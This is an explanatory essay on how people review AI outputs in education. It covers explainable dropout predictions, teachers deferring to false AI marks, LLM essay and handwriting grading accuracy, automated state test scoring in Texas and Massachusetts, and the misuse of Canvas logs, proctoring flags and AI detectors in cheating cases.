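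Recent studies with teachers and tutors come closer, but they are small. For *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed seven experienced teachers in China. All seven wanted to know the reasoning behind an AI's assessment, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgment. The researchers then asked 21 trainee teachers to estimate from test answers how well pupils had mastered mathematics topics. Seven trainees had no tool, seven had statistics about the test, and seven had the statistics and explanations.

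The explanations let a trainee see how the result would change if the evidence were different. Suppose a pupil gets only the first of three questions right, and the model estimates mastery at 40%. If the pupil had got only the second question right, the estimate would be 34%, so the first question counts for more than the second. A trainee who thought the estimate was wrong could also enter her own figure and see which answers the model would predict for a pupil with that level of mastery.

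Wei and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their platform reduced errors and encouraged trainees to reason from evidence instead of scores. The evidence is weak because each group had only seven people. The researchers also measured errors against estimates that the same type of model had made from a larger set of answers, so some of the improvement may only show that trainees learned to agree with the model. The task is also more like marking an essay than forecasting dropout, because trainees can check the pupil's answers.

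In *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026), eight tutors who used recommendations about pupils' effort and progress found the accompanying explanations helpful for planning, but wanted to make the final decisions themselves. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices, but it also warns of over-reliance. Explanations may therefore help new counsellors more than experienced ones, although new counsellors may also know less about their pupils.

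People without outside information can sometimes improve predictions too. In *Bidirectional Human–AI Collaboration for Equitable Student Performance Prediction via Deep Uncertainty Learning*, Zong, Zhang and colleagues used software to pick out the students whose results a model seemed most likely to get wrong. People recruited online then predicted those students' grades from charts of the students' activity and of how the model separated one grade from another. Combining the human and AI predictions raised a standard measure of accuracy by about 5% and reduced a measure of unequal errors by about 39%. These improvements can't be attributed to the charts alone, because the method also determined which students people reviewed and how much weight their answers got.

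### What an explanation leaves out

A method like SHAP calculates an explanation from the model and the student's record, so it adds no new facts about the student. Two students with identical records get the same score and the same explanation, even if one will drop out and the other will graduate. A counsellor can tell them apart only with information from outside the record, though the explanation may help her decide what to look for.

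For the same reason, an explanation can't show that somebody recorded an input wrongly. If a late bus makes Sam miss the register five times, the model counts five absences, and the explanation lists "attendance" as a factor just as it would if he had stayed in bed. Activity logs can mislead in the same way, and universities have also misread them as evidence of cheating. An adviser who sees that attendance matters most still has to check the attendance record, but she at least knows to check it first.

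Explaining a prediction does not identify the cause of a student's difficulty. Suppose Sam submits little work because he has a night job. The model gives higher risk scores to students who submit less, so two more submissions would lower his score enough to remove the flag. Uploading two blank files would have the same effect, although he would not have learned anything or slept more.

Some of the university teachers who chose between the three charts confused predicting a result with causing it. The charts could show that time spent watching videos was important to a prediction, but not that watching more would help a student pass. An adviser who makes the same mistake could send Sam to a study skills course when he needs money.

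### What students consider fair

Students may accept a prediction more readily if they can understand it. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, tested this with 1,047 students in Germany. Each student saw one decision tree, a chart of successive questions about a student's record that ends in a prediction of dropout or success. The simple version had two levels of questions, and the complex version had up to five. A caption gave the tree's accuracy as either 95% or 65%.

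The researchers asked about informational fairness, which is whether the reasons for a prediction are clear and coherent, and distributive fairness, which is whether people get the results they deserve. The simple tree scored about 0.3 points higher on both, a small effect on a five-point scale.

Accuracy made no detectable difference to either kind of perceived fairness. Participants noticed the difference in accuracy, rating the 95% trees about half a point higher for it, but they judged a tree that was wrong for 35 students in 100 about as fair as one that was wrong for five. They might have cared more if the predictions had been about them. Lünich and Keller acknowledge that nobody in the experiment faced consequences from an error.

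Students who said they understood the tree also rated it much fairer. The researchers did not test their understanding, so some of these students could have misread the tree. The result also doesn't show that better understanding would make students think a system fairer, because students who liked the tree may have given it high ratings on every question. A university that wants to know whether its system treats students fairly will have to examine the system's errors, because students could rate a clear but inaccurate chart highly.

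### Explanations for developers and appeals

Even if explanations don't improve a reviewer's decisions, developers can use them to find oddities in a model, particularly with help from someone who knows the course. In *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*, Duan, Bo and colleagues worked with the instructor of a computing course with 131 students. They built four models to predict final exam scores and showed him explanations based on Shapley values. In three of the models, a higher score on the exercises lowered the predicted exam score. This puzzled the instructor, who worried about the effect on students who had done the exercises well.

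The researchers found that students who scored 71 to 80 on the exam had done slightly better on the exercises than those who scored above 80. The strongest students had also tended to spend less time on the exercises. The researchers and the instructor then replaced the exercise score and the time spent with a single input, the score per minute. The average error fell from 8.4 to 7.5 exam points for one model and by about 0.2 points for two others, and barely changed for the fourth.

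These gains are small, and the researchers measured them on only about 40 students, so they could be due to chance. The instructor found the new models more intuitive, but that doesn't make them more correct, because the original pattern was in the data. The explanation was useful because it led people to investigate, and those people had the whole dataset and the power to change the model. A counsellor who sees one pupil's chart has neither, so a school that wants this benefit needs a way for her to report strange explanations to the developers.

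Explanations can also support appeals, and some laws give people a right to an explanation. Sam can hardly dispute a risk of 45%, but if the university tells him that attendance contributed most, he can ask to see the register and point out the days when his bus was late. The university can then correct the record and recalculate the score. Even if his adviser would have made the same decision anyway, Sam has had a chance to challenge the evidence.

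Because explanation methods can disagree, a university could choose whichever one makes its decision look most reasonable, and a student might use an appeal to contest an input that another method would have ranked near the bottom. A readable rule avoids these problems because both sides can apply it to the corrected record and get the same answer.

Students also need an explanation that won't discourage them. One tutor in *From Heuristics to Analytics* objected to showing children a label such as "low learning rate". A list of missed classes or assignments would be kinder and more useful for an appeal, since a pupil can dispute a date in the register but can't check her own learning rate.

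## Teachers reviewing marks given by AI

In an experiment in Greece, teachers reviewing marks given by AI often left part of an obvious mistake uncorrected. This happened even though marking should be one of the easier places for a reviewer to catch mistakes, since a teacher who doubts a mark can read the pupil's work and mark it herself.

### A false mark of five out of ten

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, recruited 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject with five answers, and a list that labelled every answer right or wrong. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always false. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly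 attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then asked the teacher what mark the work deserved. They measured

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the harsh 5 alone has a gap of 3. If she raises it to 7, the gap is 1.

| False mark | Fair mark | Teachers | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
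| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 677 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 662 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points. Dividing this estimate by the average gap for a colleague's mark gives the paper's headline figure of 22%. The estimate adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and usual leniency, among other things. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%, which is within the interval.

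When the mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval around that estimate is wide enough to include an effect of 0.3 points in either direction, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

The size of the gaps matters more than the label. If every teacher had left the harsh 5 unchanged, the average gap would have been 3, and it was about half that under either label. Teachers therefore left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it, and somewhat more when the mark was labelled as AI's. The average gaps were larger for the lenient mark. It is unclear how much of this was deference to the 5, because no teacher marked the work without first seeing a mark. Some might have given a similar mark anyway, perhaps because they thought the wrong answer was a serious one.

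### Which teachers deferred, and why

The label's effect on harsh marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). It was small and not significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, and those with less technological confidence or only a first degree. The effect did not differ significantly between men and women. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some groups overlap. Still, a school has no reason from these results to assume that its most technologically confident teachers will be its best reviewers.

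After grading, teachers rated the ability, responsibility and three other qualities of whoever had given the 5. The researchers calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately and the ratings overlap. On this account, teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent.

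This explanation is only suggestive. A teacher who had already left the 5 in place may have rated its source highly to justify her decision. The explanation also fits badly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. If a higher opinion of ability goes with a wider gap, teachers' lower opinion of the AI should have narrowed the gap.

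The teachers were wary of AI marking in general. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Some wrote that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life, which an AI would not know about. Using such outside information is more debatable in marking than in advising. An adviser who learns that a student has no permanent home can offer different help. Raising an essay's mark for the same reason may be kind, but it makes the mark a less accurate record of what the student wrote.

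### An error that was easy to see

Neither kind of opacity prevented these teachers from correcting the mark. The data were clear because the list showed which answers were right. The teachers could find the fair mark by counting the right answers and doubling the number, without knowing how the AI had arrived at 5. They were also free to change the mark. They had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but on average they still left about half of the harsh error in place. Reviewers may therefore not use the information they need even when they have it.

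The implications for more difficult marking are less clear. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to notice subtle ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the AI label would have a larger effect. A teacher with an ambiguous essay might rely more on the suggested mark, or might trust her own reading more because she expects markers to differ. The researchers accept both possibilities.

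The experiment also can't show how often teachers miss such errors at work. No pupil's result depended on the answers, the survey took a median of seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. At work, teachers may take more care because they have to face the pupil afterwards, or less if they have many scripts to finish by a deadline.

### Editing AI feedback at Michigan

Human review of AI marking had a better result in a 2026 trial at the University of Michigan. Researchers there built FeedbackWriter, which drafts comments on essays for teaching assistants. It uses a checklist of what a good answer contains. For each item, it finds the relevant passage, checks whether the essay meets the requirement and suggests a comment, which the teaching assistant can accept, change or discard.

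Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a trial with 354 students and 11 assistants in an introductory economics course. Each student drafted two essays and revised them after receiving feedback, which was AI-assisted for one essay and came from an unaided assistant for the other. Revisions were significantly better after the AI-assisted feedback, by about half a standard deviation, or roughly the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles.

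Assistants changed about 12% of the AI's judgements and agreed with the rest. The university takes these changes as evidence that human oversight matters, but the figures don't show whether the assistants changed the right judgements. The Greek researchers had planted an error and knew the fair mark, so they could measure what teachers missed.

The trial also had no group of students who received unedited AI feedback. It shows that the AI helped the assistants, but not whether the assistants improved on the AI's feedback, so it did not test the claim that AI can't replace instructors.

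Review may have been easier than in Greece because assistants judged one requirement at a time, with the relevant passage highlighted, instead of accepting or rejecting a total mark. A poor comment also does less harm than a wrong mark, since the student can ignore it when revising.

### How accurately AI marks

In tests published in 2026, the AI's error rate varied greatly with the kind of work, so reviewers have more mistakes to catch in some kinds than in others.

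In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on photographs of students' work from two university courses. For each line of the marking scheme, they compared the AI's decision with the instructor's. Depending on the question, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructor 89% to 99% of the time, GPT-5-mini 89% to 98%, and GPT-5.1 87% to 95%. Accuracy on whole answers is lower. If a question has five lines in its marking scheme and the AI is right on each one 89% of the time, it will get all five right for only 56% of answers if its errors are independent. The share will be higher if errors cluster in the same answers, as they probably do when a photograph is blurred.

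Most of Gemini's errors (87%) came from misreading the student's work. When a photograph was blurred or rotated, the models sometimes reported a correct answer that the student had not written. A reviewer who reads only the AI's transcription would see good working and agree with the mark, so she needs to look at the photograph.

Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, tested a more elaborate system on 2,000 answers by primary pupils in Singapore. Several AI models mark each answer separately, and another resolves their disagreements. The system's marks matched a reference set agreed by teachers more closely than human teachers' marks did. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, an education company. In their pilot study, a single model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 98% of one-mark questions but only 84% of two-mark questions, where an answer can earn partial credit.

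AI has been much less accurate on university essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The AI's mark was in the same degree class as the examiners' for 34% to 62% of assignments, depending on the model and the university.

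| Examiners' mark (out of 100) | Average AI error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above (first class) | −11.9 |

When the examiners' marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the AI models' marks were on average only 2.5 to 3 points apart. A second examiner would also narrow the gap somewhat, because they would not reproduce all of the first one's high and low marks. In an older study of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two examiners' marks on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both examiners use the scale equally widely, a 10-point difference between two essays from one examiner becomes about 5 to 9 points from the other, which is still much wider than the gap between the AI models' marks.

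Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini less accurate. Telling them not to bunch their marks in the middle did not help either. Marked examples might have helped, but the models were given none. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. No model was best at all three universities, so a university would need to test any model on its own students' work.

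The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the models gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. It suggests using AI as a second check, where the examiner looks again at an essay if the AI's mark is very different from their own. The examiner could still judge independently. But because AI marks cluster in the middle, the largest differences would mostly occur on very good and very weak essays, whether or not the examiner had made a mistake. A university would have to correct for this clustering first.

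### Sending only uncertain answers to a person

If a teacher re-marks everything, the AI saves her little time. Some systems therefore give each mark a confidence value, which estimates how likely it is to match a person's, and send the teacher only the answers below a set threshold. In this invented example, an AI has marked 1,000 answers and got 100 wrong.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong marks |
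|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 80 | 38 |
| 60–80% | 150 | 40 |
| Above 80% | 770 | 22 |

With a threshold of 60%, the teacher reads 80 answers and can correct 38 marks. With a threshold of 80%, she reads 230 answers and can correct 78. To find the other 22 wrong marks, she would have to read another 770 answers, of which about one in 35 has a wrong mark. She corrects all 78 only if she notices every wrong mark she is shown. If she missed half of those 78, 61 wrong marks would remain in total.

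Uma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 22% of wrong scores had high confidence. Such errors can arise because the confidence value often depends on the same patterns as the mark. If a model has learned that long, fluent essays do well, it may give a fluent but mistaken essay a high mark with high confidence.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help, since Corsi and colleagues found the answers uninformative. Another option is to have several models mark the same work and call in a person when they disagree. But in the same study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the examiners. A university that skipped review whenever the models agreed would miss many of these errors.

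A stricter confidence threshold catches more errors but gives people more to check. Levine and colleagues describe a 2025 study of a handwritten calculus exam in which GPT-5 did the initial grading and a confidence-based method chose what people should check. People had to review 70% of the items, so the software could spare them at most 30% of the marking, before counting setup time.

### Essay scoring in Texas

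Texas uses a confidence threshold on a very large scale. In December 2023, the state began using an automated engine to score written answers on its STAAR school tests. The engine is trained on answers that people have scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that at least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, whose scores are final. Only people score answers in Spanish.

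The system saves a lot of labour. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. The redesigned tests had many more written questions, and officials quoted in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* said that scoring them all by hand would have cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

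The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, covers 9.7 million answers. People scored about 28% of them.

| Why a person scored the answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 10% |
| Low confidence | 16% |
| Unusual words or an unusual score | 2% |

The state's contractor calculated confidence with another model, fitted to answers that both people and the engine had scored, which predicts when the two scores will match. The tenth of answers with the lowest confidence was meant to go to a person. The actual share was 16% because the contractor rebuilt the engine with answers from that spring's tests, and people scored anything that either version had flagged. Because the threshold is a percentile, it reflects a choice about how much people should read and does not guarantee any level of accuracy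 for the remaining answers.

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them as the false 5 may have influenced the Greek teachers. It is less clear whether it is enough for reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict pupils' final grades with AI help. Those who made their own prediction first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. However, forecasting differs from marking, and the trainees had no work to reread.

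The technical report shows how well the confidence values worked on short answers, worth one or two points.

| Short answers | Two people gave the same score | Engine matched the final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine did worse on the low-confidence answers, as it should if the confidence values are useful. These figures imply that the engine's score differs from the human score on about 129 of every 1,000 short answers, but only about 50 of those differences are among the 180 or so answers with low confidence. The threshold would not send the other 80 or so to a person. These are rough estimates, and the engine isn't always wrong when the scores differ, since two people also disagree on about 15% of short answers.

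The engine scored the ideas in each essay on a scale from 0 to 6. Its score differed from the human score by at least two points for 7% to 13% of the essays in the random sample, depending on the school grade. Two human readers of the same essay, scoring ideas from 0 to 3, gave identical scores only 60% to 69% of the time. The agency concludes that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. It found similar levels of agreement for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White students, and for students learning English.

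About a tenth of essays automatically got a zero without human review. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or were mainly text copied from the test. The rules on length and copying are simple enough for a parent to understand and challenge. People did check answers that the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, but they gave nearly all of them a zero too, and the agency is considering whether to stop these checks.

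A family or school district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The fee was $50 when The Texas Tribune reported on the system, and the agency waives it if the score changes. In 2025, about a third of the tests that Dallas sent for rescoring received higher scores. The district chose which tests to send, so this share isn't the engine's error rate, but it shows that rescoring can help students if somebody requests it and can risk the fee. Rescoring also requires a piece of work to reread, which many pupils in England lacked when they disputed their calculated exam grades in 2020.

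Score changes in Texas don't always mean the scoring engine made a mistake. One review raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts after experts rescored answers consisting of a number, word or phrase. The Texas Education Agency said the engine had graded none of those answers, according to The Texas Tribune.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

In 2025, AI wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the MCAS, the state tests in Massachusetts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average about ten per district.

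A teacher in Lowell noticed errors in AI-scored MCAS essays in mid-July, while districts were looking at preliminary results. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* quotes Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in the Lowell school district, as saying that two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she re-rated it as a six. In grades three to five, an essay can earn up to four points for its ideas and three for its English, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and resolved the issue by early August.

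A confidence threshold would have caught these essays only if the fault had also lowered their confidence values. A random check of one essay in ten would have covered 75,000 essays, including about 140 of the 1,400 affected. That is too few to noticeably change the average agreement between people and the software, especially if the two often differ by a point or two. Somebody would have had to look at the large differences one by one to notice a zero beside a human score of six.

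The teacher and Crocker-Roberge could check the scores by reading the essays and comparing them with the scoring scale. They did not need to understand the software or have statewide results. The state also gave districts time to report errors before the results became final.

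## Activity logs and AI detectors as evidence of cheating

The teacher in Lowell could check a doubtful score by reading the essay. A university that suspects a student of cheating at home can rarely check directly, because nobody watched the student work. It relies instead on indirect evidence, such as website logs, flags from exam-monitoring software or AI detector scores. Reviewers have misread such evidence, and accused students often could not examine it.

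### The Dartmouth accusations

In January 2021, a faculty member at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine reported possible cheating during remote exams. The school required students to run ExamSoft, a program that stopped them from looking up study materials on their exam device. Students also had to keep a backup device nearby, and administrators feared that some had used it to read course material on Canvas, the school's course website. According to The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021), the school's conduct committee had technology staff audit Canvas activity during more than 3,000 sittings of 18 exams.

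The staff searched for activity on a course's home page during an exam, followed by activity on a study page related to the exam question. "The data is very clear in describing that behavior," said Sean McNamara, Dartmouth's senior director of information security. The audit found 38 potential cases. The committee quickly dropped some of them because a professor had told students to use Canvas. In mid-March, it charged 17 students.

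People made all the decisions that followed. The committee had ten voting faculty members, a non-voting chair and two students, according to *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy* in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. The committee dismissed seven cases. On 16 April it announced penalties for the other ten students, including three expulsions and at least three suspensions.

Nine of the ten had pleaded guilty. Students said the student affairs office had advised them to plead guilty even though they denied cheating. The dean, Duane Compton, denied that the office had given this advice. If students expected a lighter penalty for confessing, their pleas were weak evidence that the committee had read the logs correctly.

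Compton dismissed all the charges on 9 June and apologised to the students. In an email that Valley News quoted, he cited "new information received from our learning management system provider". The New York Times accepted that some students may have cheated, but the school no longer stood by its evidence against any of them.

### How a log entry appears without a click

Suppose a medical student named Nadia revises on her tablet the night before an exam. She opens the neurology home page and a practice quiz in separate tabs, then goes to bed without logging out. Code in an open Canvas page contacts the server automatically, for example to check for new messages.

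Nadia does not touch the tablet during the exam. It lies face down on her desk, but its browser contacts Canvas again, or finishes loading a page that had stalled, using her login. The server records her account, the address requested and the time of each request. An analyst later compares this log with the exam record and finds activity on the neurology home page, then on the practice quiz, while Nadia was answering a question about neurology.

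The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined logs from the Dartmouth case and concluded that they could not show whether a student had opened a file deliberately (EFF, 2021). Some entries fell in the same second that the student was entering something into the exam, and most of the files had little to do with the test. In NHPR's *Amid Cheating Allegations, Many Dartmouth Medical Students Deny Charges*, a New York Times reporter explained that a software engineer at the paper had also studied Canvas's code and found several ways it could create activity data with nobody using the device.

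### What the committee would have needed to know

The school heard this explanation more than two weeks before it punished anyone, when EFF and the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a free-speech group, wrote to Compton on 30 March. School officials said their analysis had already discounted automated activity and that a legal consulting firm had validated it. Committee members therefore had to judge whether the staff had filtered out automated entries correctly, which takes different knowledge from judging a medical student's work.

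Canvas records some information that would have helped. It flags whether a user or an automatic process made each request, according to *Users*, a technical page from Instructure, the company that owns Canvas. The history file that administrators can download leaves this flag out, so a reviewer who relied on that file might not know the flag existed. Canvas also estimates how long a user interacted with each page. The accused students received neither the flags nor the time estimates, according to The New York Times.

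A complete log would have been even more useful. If Nadia's tablet contacted Canvas at similar intervals before, during and after the exam, an automatic process would be the likely cause. The log would also show which other pages the tablet refreshed. If it had refreshed twelve tabs, a spreadsheet that listed only the two about neurology would make her look as if she were searching for an answer. EFF (2021) warns students that schools often share only the incriminating entries.

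The committee also needed to know how often devices produced the pattern when no one was cheating. If this happened in 1% of sittings, a search of 3,000 sittings would find about 30 such matches, not far below the 38 the audit found. The staff could have estimated this rate by searching for the same pattern at times when no exam was taking place.

Compton argued that the committee's many dismissals showed it had been careful. The dismissals show that reviewers could use outside information, such as a professor's permission to use Canvas, but correcting the technical error depended largely on what accused students could find out themselves. One student got a case dismissed with an analysis by a cybersecurity expert, and EFF says that only students with access to technical experts had their charges dropped quickly.

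Instructure already stated in its 2021 documentation that Canvas data were not meant for high-stakes analysis of individuals. In its current guide, it states that page views "should not be used to assess academic integrity". Some universities still consult the data. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee directs instructors to Canvas data when they suspect that a student has misused AI, but says that the data are not enough on their own to support an allegation.

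### Exam-monitoring flags that nobody reviews

Exam-monitoring software records students through their webcams and flags behaviour such as talking, leaving the seat or looking away from the screen. An instructor can check a flag by watching the recording and can usually recognise a harmless cause, such as a barking dog, but finding time to watch the recordings is difficult.

The American monitoring company ProctorU (2021) found that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its AI had flagged. It also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where faculty reviewed 14%. Both figures are at least five years old and may not describe current practice. ProctorU calculated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours, or about three and a half minutes per student.

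In May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling monitoring that relied on AI alone. It had sold its cheapest package on the condition that instructors would review the AI's reports, according to *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021), but instructors were not doing so. Two ProctorU employees would now review the footage before a report reached the university.

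ProctorU had a commercial interest in this change because it sold human monitoring. Respondus, a rival, replied that universities typically paid less than 25 cents a session for its automated service, while live monitoring often cost $25. At those prices, one session for a class of 150 would cost less than $38 with the automated service and $3,750 with live monitoring, which helps explain why universities buy automated monitoring.

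Whether an unreviewed flag harms a student depends on how the institution uses it. Shea Swauger, a librarian at the University of Colorado at Denver who criticises these tools, said that some institutions use them only as a deterrent and rarely discipline anyone, while others may act on reports without reviewing them. At institutions that do, a student could be penalised because a dog triggered a flag. Swauger also argued that monitoring companies avoid responsibility by leaving every decision to the institution. According to EFF, Proctorio, another monitoring company, takes the position that these decisions belong to the institution.

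### How often AI detectors raise false alarms

AI detectors look for wording patterns more typical of a language model than of a person. Universities have reason to want them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to an American master's programme that banned AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written.

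The best commercial detectors now very rarely flag text written without AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The Decoder reported that Pangram's error rates were close to zero and that GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of longer texts. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human writing, according to BFI's research summary of the same title (2025).

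Three later tests found similarly low rates for Pangram and GPTZero. The first row below comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the second from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), and the third from the research group Epoch AI, whose results The Decoder reported.

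| Human-written texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 research abstracts | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| 306 research abstracts from 2013–15 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |

Zero in 306 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and none of these texts were student essays. But Isley and colleagues also found that GPTZero flagged almost none of the admissions essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have influenced them. Unlike some earlier research, they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

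None of these studies tested Turnitin, the detector used in both disputes described below. In Turnitin's own test, its detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites a later Turnitin figure of 0.51%. At the 0.7% rate, a student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree has a 24% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because Melbourne warns that formulaic writing may be more prone to false alarms, so some students probably face a higher risk than others.

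The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish abstracts that people had written. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags correctly identified text that AI had changed, but they would not be evidence of misconduct at a university that allows such editing. The researchers told the model to improve the prose, so the results may not apply to a simple grammar check.

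Students who try to hide their use of AI are more likely to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program designed to defeat detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged no more than 4% of them. A university that relies on these scores could therefore accuse a student who openly had AI polish an essay but miss one who had AI write an entire essay and then disguised it.

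### Why a teacher can't check the score

A Turnitin report gives the percentage of the text that the software predicts AI wrote, and highlights those passages. A score of 84% doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the student cheated. The highlighting shows a teacher which sentences the software flagged but not why. Unlike in a case of copying, the teacher has no original to compare them with.

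The teacher's own impression of the style is not a good check either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given an AI-written essay and a human-written one, the officers' ratings would correctly identify which was which about 70% of the time. Because GPTZero's labels were used as the correct answers, this figure partly measures agreement with the software. Still, the best detectors raise so few false alarms that a teacher who dismisses a detector's flag because an essay sounds human will probably be wrong more often than right.

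So a reviewer needs a different kind of evidence. Turnitin says that its score "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student" and recommends human judgment. Melbourne tells staff that a high score does not justify even an allegation, and suggests looking for invented references, unusual file data, or a marked difference from the student's earlier work. An invented reference is useful because the teacher can search for it and the student can try to explain it. Unusual language is weaker support because the detector's score is already based on the language.

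### Disputes at two universities

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an ABC News report. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That share is not the detector's false-alarm rate, because the university may have wrongly dismissed or upheld some cases.

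ACU also said it had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC suggest that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay had scored 84%, asked for more evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she did not get a graduate job. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, and said it regretted the effect of the delays on some students.

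At Adelphi University, in New York State, two reviewers each seem to have left the decision to the other. In November 2024, a history professor, Micah Oelze, gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student in a support programme for autistic students. Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%. A tutor from the programme had helped Newby. Oelze reported Newby to the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, who told him that "Oelze has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

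Oelze then wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision". Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

In January 2026, a New York court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. The judge held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). She also criticised Adelphi for having Lacombe hear an appeal against his own decision, denying Newby an adviser, and failing to consider results from two other detectors, which had rated the essay 0% AI. She did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin was reliable.

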